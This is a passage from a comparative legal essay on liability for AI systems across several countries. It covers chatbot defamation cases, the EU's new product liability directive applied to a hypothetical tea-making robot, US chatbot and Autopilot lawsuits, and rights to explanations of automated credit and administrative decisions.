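| | Munich (AI Overviews) | Georgia (Walters) | Hangzhou (Liang) | British Columbia (Moffatt) |
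|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose statement was it? | Google's | The ruling did not turn on this | The promise was not the company's | Air Canada's |
| Was fault needed? | No, for an order to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did warnings or links help the company? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Interim injunction, appeal announced | Claim failed | Claim failed, final | About C$812 |

The companies won one case and lost one in each tradition. Warnings, or links to correct information, helped the company in Georgia and Hangzhou but not in Munich or British Columbia. Differences in the facts probably explain much of this split. Riehl and Liang were using general chatbots that displayed warnings, whereas the Munich judges noted that the overview itself did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The airline customer in British Columbia had even less reason to doubt what the chatbot said.

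The two civil law courts also disagreed about how much control a company has over its AI system. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence its algorithms, while the Hangzhou court rejected strict liability partly because the company had too little control over what its model generated. Neither code addresses this question, so the difference must come from the judges, the type of claim or, in China, the stated aim of protecting the industry.

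Free-speech law explains why American libel claimants must prove fault better than the common law does. The common law of libel did not originally require fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a barrister named Artemus Jones successfully sued an English newspaper over a story about a fictional churchwarden of the same name, although the writer and editor said they had never heard of him. The case is an early parallel to AI hallucination. Parliament has since softened the rule, but English claimants still do not generally have to prove carelessness. American claimants do, because the Supreme Court read that requirement into the First Amendment. English law also normally requires the defendant to prove that a damaging statement is true, and the Munich judges did the same with the most damaging factual claims. On these points, Germany is closer to England than the United States is.

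The type of remedy made an even bigger difference. The Munich publishers asked only for an order to stop, which did not require them to prove fault or loss, and they got it within four months of complaining. Walters sought damages and lost after almost two years. Eugene Volokh, who has written at length about defamation by AI, expects American courts to analyse a case like the Munich one in a broadly similar way, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. But he thinks a temporary injunction would be harder to obtain.

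However, the remedy is partly connected to legal tradition. English judges have been reluctant to grant interim injunctions in libel cases since *Bonnard v Perryman* (1891), long before the American rulings on the First Amendment and in a country without a written constitution. They cited the importance of free speech and the principle that a jury should decide whether a statement was libellous. Because juries in private disputes are a common law institution, part of the gap between Munich and Minnesota may come from common law procedure, though not from the common law's reliance on precedent.

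Precedent mattered a great deal in Munich. The judges had two short provisions of an old code, a right that other judges had created in 1954, and two earlier rulings on Google. They compared the facts, worked out why the Federal Court of Justice had been lenient with search engines, and concluded that its reasons did not apply to AI Overviews. An American judge would call this distinguishing a precedent. According to Song and Wu, a judge of the Hangzhou court defended fault liability by arguing that the standard of care could evolve from case to case as the technology changes. Yang and Zhang made a similar argument for the common law.

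Legal tradition is easier to see in the courts' vocabulary than in the outcome. The Hangzhou court separated financial loss from violations of absolute rights, a distinction familiar from German law, and applied the Austrian jurist Walter Wilburg's method of weighing several factors together. Canadian and American courts would ask more simply whether the company had taken reasonable care. Liang would probably not have done better under that test, since he had proved no loss.

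These cases also count against the prediction that civil law countries would rely mainly on rules set in advance. Injured people in all four countries brought ordinary lawsuits, and the Munich judges found that the AI Act gave the publishers no claim of their own. Chinese regulations did influence the Hangzhou ruling, since the court used them to classify the chatbot as a service. But false statements are only one kind of harm, and lawsuits have long been the usual remedy for them.

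French and Estonian law also differ from German law. French law deals with public defamation mainly through a press statute of 1881, not the Civil Code. The Cour de cassation does not let claimants avoid the statute by relying on article 1240 of the Code, and they usually have only three months to sue. In 2009 Estonia's Supreme Court held a news site, Delfi, responsible as a publisher for its readers' anonymous comments, even though it had removed them on the day it received a complaint. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the result in 2015. A court willing to treat readers' comments as a company's publication would probably treat text written by the company's own AI the same way.

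## Who pays when an AI system injures someone?

A false statement usually harms its victim's finances or reputation. Someone with a physical injury has a stronger claim, because all five countries protect life and health more firmly than money, but proving what went wrong is difficult.

Suppose a woman buys a kitchen robot that makes tea. It works safely for a year. One night the manufacturer sends it a software update, and the next morning the robot pours boiling water over her arm. She needs a skin graft and misses two months of work.

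### What the owner has to prove

The injured person has to prove three things. First, in a fault claim, the defendant carelessly breached a duty to her, or in a product claim, the defendant supplied a defective product. Second, she suffered damage, which her medical bills and payslips show. Third, she has to prove causation. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe the minimum test that legal systems share, which is that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct or the risk it created.

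If a kettle had burned her, an engineer could take it apart and find the broken thermostat. The robot's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusted automatically, and none of its code is an instruction to pour water on people. The cause might be the new software, the training data, a dirty camera or a combination. The robot may behave perfectly when an expert tests it. The manufacturer holds the test results and perhaps the only logs, and its next update could overwrite the software the robot was running at the time.

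Carelessness is harder to prove than a defect. The owner would have to identify a precaution that the company skipped, and the company could answer that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think this answer will sometimes be true. They oppose wider strict liability because they think it would discourage innovation and avoid the problem rather than solve it. They propose guarantee schemes, modelled on those in finance and funded at least partly by the AI industry, to pay victims whose lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. The EU has mostly chosen strict liability.

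### Software becomes a product in the EU

Since 1985 an EU directive has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), defines software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

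A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. In the Georgia and Hangzhou chatbot cases, by contrast, warnings helped the companies.

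The robot's update matters because the robot was safe when sold. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if these were within the manufacturer's control.

The directive also deals with evidence. Once the owner has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the company present technical material in a form that other people can understand. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

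- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, she needs to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

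The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A tea robot scalding its owner seems an equally obvious malfunction, so she could win her case without anyone finding out what happened inside the software.

The presumption about safety rules complicates the prediction that civil law countries would rely on rules set in advance while common law countries relied on lawsuits. In the EU, breaking a rule set in advance makes the lawsuit easier to win. For instance, a robot without the legally required logging functions is presumed defective. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin who advised the German parliament on the directive, points out in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) that one article treats a breach of safety rules as a defect in itself, while another treats it only as grounds for presuming one. He expects the EU's Court of Justice to resolve the contradiction,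 so even this detailed legislation will depend on a precedent.

One remaining defence protects a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. It seems to suit AI companies, since developers often cannot predict what their systems will do, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has used the defence successfully in Germany in about 40 years. Those cases involved older kinds of product, however, and AI will test the defence much harder.

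### Germany has its law; France and Estonia have little room to differ

Germany's parliament passed its version in October 2026, and it applies from 9 December. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) calls it the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability law since 1989.

Disclosure was the most controversial part. A German claimant traditionally has to bring her own evidence and cannot search the other side's files for it. The national chamber of commerce (DIHK) objected in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the new rules contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure. Other critics warned of American "discovery", in which each side can demand large quantities of documents from the other. Wagner replied that the time to object had been during the negotiations in Brussels.

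The fears also look exaggerated. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimated that disclosure might, nationwide, cost state courts about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000. A single American product case can cost far more than that. The German right to disclosure arises only after the claimant has sued, and it does not extend to third parties such as the safety authorities to which manufacturers report problems.

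France and Estonia have the same deadline and must enact almost the same text, because member states may adopt stricter or milder rules than the directive's only where it allows them to. Wagner recalls that the Court of Justice has enforced such limits before, when it ruled against France for extending the 1985 regime to property used for business. The most important choice left to national parliaments is whether to restrict the defence based on the state of knowledge. Germany kept the defence.

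If a country misses the deadline, the robot's owner cannot rely on the directive against a private company. She would have to use the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording permits.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the legislation, the new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Robots already in people's kitchens stay under the old law. However, a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product for liability purposes, so a large enough update in 2027 might bring a robot from 2025 under the new rules. Courts will have to decide which updates are large enough to count.

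### When the robot burns a guest

If the robot scalds a visitor who then sues the owner rather than the manufacturer, the directive does not apply, because the owner neither made nor supplied the robot. National injury law applies instead, and it differs sharply among the three EU countries.

In Germany the guest relies on section 823 of the Civil Code and has to prove that the owner was careless, for example by showing that she ignored an earlier spill. If the robot had never malfunctioned before, the guest will probably lose.

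In France the guest relies on article 1242 of the Civil Code, which now contains the phrase that the Cour de cassation interpreted in the Jand'heur case. The owner is the robot's keeper, so she is liable even if she did nothing wrong, though her home insurer will usually pay. If the owner is the one burned, the article does little for her, because she was the keeper and French courts generally apply the product liability rules to claims against the manufacturer.

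Estonia has a narrower strict liability rule. Its Law of Obligations Act makes a person who controls a major source of danger liable without fault. The act defines such a source as a thing or activity that may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles it with due care. The act also makes the person in control of a motor vehicle strictly liable, so a self-driving van would be covered, but a tea robot probably would not qualify as a major source of danger. The guest still has an advantage over a German guest, because once she shows that the owner unlawfully caused the injury, the owner has to disprove fault.

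An American guest would normally have to prove negligence, much like the German guest. So the three civil law countries give three different answers, and Germany's is essentially the common law answer.

German judges have sometimes shifted the burden of proof without a statute requiring it. In 1968, for example, the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer whose chickens had died after a vet gave them a contaminated fowl pest vaccine. The court required the manufacturer to prove that it had not been at fault. Wagner credits this decision with establishing producer liability as a field of German law. It remains important because the directive does not compensate for damage to property used only for business, so a café whose robot burns down the kitchen would have to sue under section 823.

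The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have given people who sue under national injury law a right to evidence, and a presumption about causation if the defendant withheld it. Bauer reports that no successor has been proposed.

Wagner approves of the withdrawal but says it leaves a gap. German law lets patent owners, cartel victims, investors and now claimants under the product liability act obtain evidence from their opponents. Victims of road accidents have no such right, and apparently neither does someone who sues the same manufacturer over the same product under section 823. Wagner calls it absurd to treat patent claims as more important than claims for the gravest injuries, and he wants a general right to evidence in all civil lawsuits. That seems better than a special rule for AI, because the scalded guest needs the robot's logs as much as the owner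 does, whether or not the robot contains a neural network.

### American courts and the chatbot as a product

Bills on AI liability are before Congress, but for now injured Americans rely mainly on state law. They can usually sue a manufacturer both for negligence and under strict product liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in 1963 and most states soon followed. For design claims, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so strict liability involves much of the same inquiry as negligence. California law is more favorable to claimants in some cases, because once they prove that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

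A kitchen robot is clearly a product, but a chatbot is harder to classify. The leading decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to accept, at that stage, that the words were speech.

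Garcia never got a ruling on whether the design was defective. She and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with the companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that the company had been negligent.

The distinction between design and ideas predates chatbots, and courts in both traditions have applied it. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to two readers who had relied on it and needed liver transplants, because the ideas in a book are not a product. Thirty years later the EU's Court of Justice reached the same result in a case from Austria. A newspaper column had recommended applying grated horseradish to the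 skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a severe skin reaction.

The new directive keeps this distinction, since its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. Wagner concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice would not lead to product liability even if it damaged someone's health. He supports the exclusion because, in his view, one cannot balance free expression against personality rights by testing for defectiveness.

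That reading suits wrong advice better than a case like Garcia's. Her complaint was largely about how the app worked, including its failure to keep children away from sexual and emotionally manipulative conversations. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, and under it AI developers count as manufacturers who should design software that prevents hazardous behaviour. A French or German court could therefore separate the app's design from its words, as the Florida judge did. If it did not, an American family might have a better product claim than a European one, even though EU legislation defines software as a product and American law leaves the question to the courts.

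Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument when it claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The California law does not create strict liability. A company can still argue that its system did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. The rule resembles the directive's position on unexpected behaviour, and California, a common law state, adopted it by statute before any court had needed to rule on the point.

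### China's code and the "reasonable robot"

The Hangzhou court applied the fault rule in article 1165 of China's Civil Code because it treated the chatbot as a service. A tea robot is a manufactured object, so it falls under article 1202 instead. That article makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if the producer was not careless. The injured person may claim from the producer or the seller.

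The update makes the owner's claim harder in China. The Product Quality Law releases a producer that proves the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation, a defence the EU has just restricted. The owner could answer that the update was a new product with its own defect. She could also use article 1206, which requires producers and sellers who discover a defect after the sale to warn customers or recall the product, and makes them liable for further harm if they do not. That article would help her most if other robots had already scalded people. The Chinese rules protect the first victim less than the EU's do.

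The Chinese legal scholar Weiwei Shen has proposed a different approach to accidents involving humanoid robots. Courts have long compared a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, and Shen would add a "reasonable robot" standard. Shen also proposes strict liability, centred on the manufacturer, for the decisions a robot's AI makes, and suggests "re-training" the robot as a symbolic remedy.

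Under a standard of behaviour, the claimant would not have to find an error in the software. She would only have to show that a reasonable robot does not pour boiling water on people. The EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions would help her in much the same way, as would the common law's long-standing readiness to infer negligence from accidents that do not usually happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. A "reasonable robot" standard would be more useful in less obvious accidents, such as when a self-driving van must choose between two risky manoeuvres. But judges know roughly how a careful person behaves and have no comparable experience of robots. Manufacturers would supply most of the evidence of what is normal, which could lead courts to accept whatever the industry already does.

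### The scalded owner in five countries

The table assumes that the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026 and that France and Estonia have enacted the directive.

| Country | What she must prove against the manufacturer | How she gets its records | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Obvious malfunction, injury and causal link; the defect is then presumed | Court order after she sues | Treatment, lost earnings, pain and suffering |
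| France | Same | Court order; a judge can also order evidence before a lawsuit | Full compensation, including pain and disfigurement |
| Estonia | Same | Court order after she sues | Treatment, lost earnings, pain and suffering |
| United States | Defect or negligence, injury and causal link; a jury may infer a defect from the malfunction | Discovery, including from third parties | The same losses, often in larger amounts, and sometimes punitive damages |
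| China | Defect, injury and causal link | Court order for documents; if the company refuses without good reason, the court may accept her account of them | Treatment, lost earnings and compensation for serious distress; punitive damages if the company knew of the defect and the harm was serious |

Article 145 of France's Code of Civil Procedure already lets courts order the disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit, and the directive does not change national rules on pre-trial disclosure. Germany could have created a similar right but did not. Wagner saw little practical need for one, since a manufacturer that expects a disclosure order has reason to show its evidence early to discourage a hopeless lawsuit.

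### Juries, lawyers' fees and punitive damages

The owner would have a good case under the liability rules of all five countries. How much a manufacturer fears her lawsuit depends more on who decides it, who pays the legal costs and whether the award can exceed her losses than on those rules.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The driver had looked down for his dropped phone, and his car hit a couple standing beside a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish the defendant and deter others. Tesla said it would appeal.

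A German court could not have made such an award. German damages for pain and suffering rarely reach €1 million even for catastrophic injuries, and in 1992 the Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. French and Estonian law do not provide for punitive damages in product cases either. The directive requires compensation for all material losses and forbids member states to cap a company's liability, but it adds no penalty and leaves the amount for pain and suffering to national law.

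American lawyers often work for a contingency fee, which means they typically take about a third of the compensation and receive nothing if the client loses. Each side normally pays its own lawyer, so an injured person risks little by suing. In Germany, France and Estonia the loser usually pays at least part of the winner's costs, and German law allows contingency fees only in limited situations. But the American arrangement favours people with serious injuries. A lawyer who must pay expert witnesses in advance has little reason to take a case worth $5,000, whereas a German with a small burn and legal expenses insurance could sue. American law therefore probably deters rare disasters more strongly than frequent minor injuries.

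Health insurance also affects who sues. In Germany and France, public insurers pay for most treatment and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer, so the patient has less need to go to court. An American may face large medical bills and so have more reason to sue.

Much of this is specific to American law rather than common law in general. In England, judges decide nearly all injury claims without a jury, and punitive damages are rare. China, a civil law country, allows punitive damages against producers that knowingly sell defective goods.

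High stakes also encourage companies to settle, as they did with Garcia, and a settlement creates no precedent. In the European Union, the new directive requires member states to publish their final appeal judgments under it and the Commission to collect them in a public database. If American companies keep settling, European judges may eventually have more decided cases on defective AI than American judges do.

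## What explanation is owed to a person about whom a system has decided?

When software turns down an application for a loan, a benefit or a job, the applicant may learn only that it was refused. Lawmakers dealt with this problem long before AI, because human officials also refuse applications.

### Reasons before computers

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 requires authorities to state the main facts and legal grounds for their written decisions. A French statute of 1979 requires them to give reasons for decisions that go against the person concerned. Estonia has a similar rule, but its best-known dispute over automated decisions, about logging permits, mainly concerned whether an official had to take part.

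Judges in Australia and England declined to create a general duty to give reasons. In *Osmond* (1986), the High Court of Australia held that a public service board did not have to explain why it had rejected a civil servant's appeal after he was passed over for a post. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, repeated that English law had no such duty. But it held that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences were entitled to know the Home Secretary's reasons for setting their minimum terms. Without them, a prisoner could not tell whether the decision contained an error that a court would correct.

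Legislators created most of the contrast between the traditions. Before 1979, French administrative judges, like common law judges, did not recognise a general duty to give reasons, although they had made most of French administrative law themselves. Australia's parliament had already passed an act in 1977 that let people demand reasons for many federal decisions.

Judges' own rulings followed the opposite pattern. For two centuries the Cour de cassation typically decided cases in a single long sentence, often less than a page long, while English and American judges wrote dozens of pages. Common law judges' reasoning becomes law that later courts must apply, so they must set it out in full. The Cour de cassation adopted a plainer and fuller style only in 2019.

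The German act also makes an exception for authorities that issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, which may leave out the reasons if the circumstances of the case do not call for them. In the 1970s this presumably meant large batches of routine notices. So German law excused some computer-made decisions from explanation decades before France began to demand more explanation for them.

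### A refused phone contract in Austria

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision but does not define the phrase. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the judgment, a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk.

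CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency refused, citing trade secrecy. It had told her only that her score gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already said enough. CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what explanation the agency owed her.

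The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not go that far. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The agency has to explain concisely which of CK's data it used and how, however complex the system is. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

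The judges reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish to significant information. They treated these meanings as complementary.

An explanation must also describe the procedure actually applied. CK's explanation was short and readable but did not fit the result. The CJEU ruled that if the real profile differed from the one the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference. But CK could suspect a problem only because a company had refused her despite her supposedly excellent score. Someone who receives a false explanation that matches the refusal would have no such reason for suspicion.

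The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets offers a partial remedy. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that member states cannot settle the matter in advance. The safeguard will work only if authorities and courts have the time and technical skill to examine the material. The process can also be slow, as the CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after she had first won.

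### Decisions in which a person takes part

The right CK relied on certainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may not cover others. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems in use fall outside that category, so people affected by them may learn very little. Everyone can still obtain the data that an organisation holds about them, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. The CJEU's earlier SCHUFA ruling also helps, because it treats a credit agency's score as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words of Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

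Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these decisions. Under its text, the person need only show that an organisation relied on the output of a high-risk system and that the decision had legal or similarly significant effects which, in the person's own view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, even if another company built it.

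Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, though *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the European leasing association Leaseurope, notes an exception for systems that detect fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore adds most for people whose case a human decided with a system's help, and it will probably have no effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

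### When a French authority cannot explain its algorithm

France had rules on explaining algorithms before the GDPR applied. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires authorities to tell people when an individual decision is based on an algorithm and to explain the algorithm's main features on request. According to a government reply published by the French National Assembly, the act also requires authorities, under certain conditions, to publish the rules behind their main algorithms online. Unlike the GDPR right, these duties also cover decisions in which an official takes part.

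University admissions had made the subject controversial. Until 2017 a national algorithm allocated places on courses that were not allowed to select students. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes how the algorithm ranked applicants by home district, then by the order of their preferences, then by family situation. If applicants were still tied, the system assigned them random numbers, so some students lost places by lottery.

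In 2018 parliament allowed authorities to make more decisions by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged the law. They argued that self-learning systems could change their own rules, so officials would not know which rules they had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but set out strict limits on decisions based solely on an algorithm:

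- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must disclose the algorithm's main features on request.
- If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- An official who hears an appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm again.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.
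- The authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it handled the person's case.

The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, concluded from the last of these that authorities may not base decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation. Officials may still take advice from a system they cannot explain, so some accounts are too broad when they describe this as a ban on all such systems.

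It is also unclear whether the limits exclude modern AI. The members of parliament who proposed the "in detail" wording intended to exclude it, since their note, published by the Assemblée nationale, gives deep learning as an example of what authorities could no longer use alone. But a neural network that its developers train once and then freeze does not revise its own rules while in use, so the ban on self-revising systems would not cover it. Its legality would depend on whether the authority could explain its results in detail. A sympathetic judge might accept a ranking of the most influential factors as an explanation, though it leaves out most of what the network does.

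France's national family benefits fund gives claimants a risk score between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose whom to inspect. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions, in which a low income or unemployment raised the score. In October 2024 it joined Amnesty International France and other organisations in challenging the system before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. An inspector, not the algorithm, decides whether to cut a benefit, so the strictest limits from 2018, which cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, do not obviously apply. Yet a family may go through an intrusive inspection because of the score and never learn why.

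### Secret scores in American courts

The United States Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Litigants have used this guarantee to challenge secret algorithms, with mixed results.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin after police linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker kept secret how it weighted the factors behind the score. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the company calculated it.

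In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate his risk score, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Wisconsin judges may consider such scores but may not let them decide the sentence, and reports containing a score must carry warnings, including one that the method is secret. The court never examined how the score weighted the answers and records. Under the CJEU's approach, the maker would have had to show the weighting to the judges, who would then have decided what Loomis could see.

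Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it aimed to dismiss most of those with low scores. The software company treated its code as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with more access than any teacher had. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes that could lead to their dismissal. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

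The Houston judge reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep its secret. The Conseil constitutionnel adopted almost the same rule when it reviewed the French statute. Both put the burden of secrecy on the authority that chose the system, which seems fairer than putting it on the affected person.

The courts also answered Loomis and the Houston teachers differently partly because a score was only one consideration in his sentence but could decide whether the teachers kept their jobs. American courts therefore give some weight to whether a person actually made the decision, much as the GDPR and the French rules do. Neither case binds courts elsewhere in the country, and because the Houston case settled, no appeal court considered the judge's reasoning.

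### American statutes on refusals

Due process binds the government but not private lenders, so a rejected borrower relies instead on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons. The amendment was meant partly to expose discrimination, since a lender that has to give a reason finds it harder to hide a forbidden one.

The regulation under the act requires lenders to give specific reasons and states that failing to reach the required score is not specific enough. It contains no exception for complex models. But the official commentary does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

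States have begun to extend such duties beyond credit. Colorado's 2024 AI act provided that organisations using high-risk systems must give the principal reasons for adverse decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and insurance, and say how much the system contributed. The legislature postponed the act in August 2025, before those duties had applied to anyone. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what a common law legislature was willing to enact than of the explanations people in Colorado can now demand.

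California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for technology that wholly or largely replaces human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions must tell people beforehand and, on request, explain its logic and how it produced the result in their case. They may withhold trade secrets. The rules mention lending, but the underlying privacy act exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so most people refused a bank loan will still depend on the federal credit act for an explanation.

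### China's right to an explanation

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. The wording resembles the GDPR's, but the Chinese law does not specify how detailed an explanation must be.

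Article 50 lets people sue an organisation that refuses their request. It is hard to tell how well this works for explanations. Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments in recent years, so a shortage of reported cases would prove little.

An earlier case suggests that other claims may be easier to win. A customer of the travel company Ctrip paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room listed at about 1,377 yuan, and suspected that the company's algorithm charged loyal customers more. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing awarded her three times the overcharge for consumer fraud. The two prices were enough to prove her claim without an explanation of the algorithm.

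Chinese regulators can learn much more about an algorithm than customers can. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator.

### One refused loan in three countries

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's software combines her application with a credit agency's report, gives her 580 points when the lender requires 620, and rejects her within seconds. The main cause is two late payments last year.

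In the United States, she should receive notice within 30 days, which must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. A typical notice would list up to four factors, such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations". Because the lender used a credit report, it must also tell her the agency's name, the credit score it relied on and the main factors that lowered that score. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the lender gives no reasons, she can sue for her losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

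In Germany, a lender that rejects a consumer because of an agency's report must tell her so at once and disclose what the report contained. She can then ask both the lender and the agency how they processed her data, and they normally have a month to reply. After the CJEU's ruling, a good answer might be that she would have scored 625 if she had made the two payments on time. That would help her more than the American notice, which gives the factor but not how much it mattered.

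German lenders also face a newer duty under the EU's second consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Borrowers have a right to a clear explanation whenever a credit check involves automated processing of their data, and they may ask for a person to review the decision. The right to an explanation applies even when the software did not decide alone, so lenders cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each rejection.

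In China, the applicant can demand an explanation from the lender under Article 24 if a refused loan counts as a major effect. She can also get a free copy of her report from the central bank's credit reference centre twice a year, and she can object to errors in it. If the record of late payments is accurate, she may learn more from the report than from the lender.

| | Germany | United States | China |
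|---|---|---|---|
| What she receives without asking | Notice of the refusal and of the agency report behind it | Specific reasons, or notice of her right to them; score and main factors from the credit report | General information on how the lender uses personal data |
| What she can request | An explanation from the lender and the agency | The reasons, if the notice left them out; her credit report | An explanation from the lender; her credit report |
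| How detailed it must be | Enough to understand which data counted and how | The principal factors, but not how or why they counted | Not defined |
| What she can do if she gets no answer | Complain to a data protection authority free of charge, or sue | Sue, or complain to a regulator | Sue, or complain to a regulator |

The German column is based on the assumption that national law now matches the directive. An explanation does not entitle her to the loan in any of these jurisdictions. It is useful because she can then correct an error, pay her bills on time for a year, or discover that the lender used a factor the law forbids.

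### Does an explanation serve a lawsuit or stand on its own?

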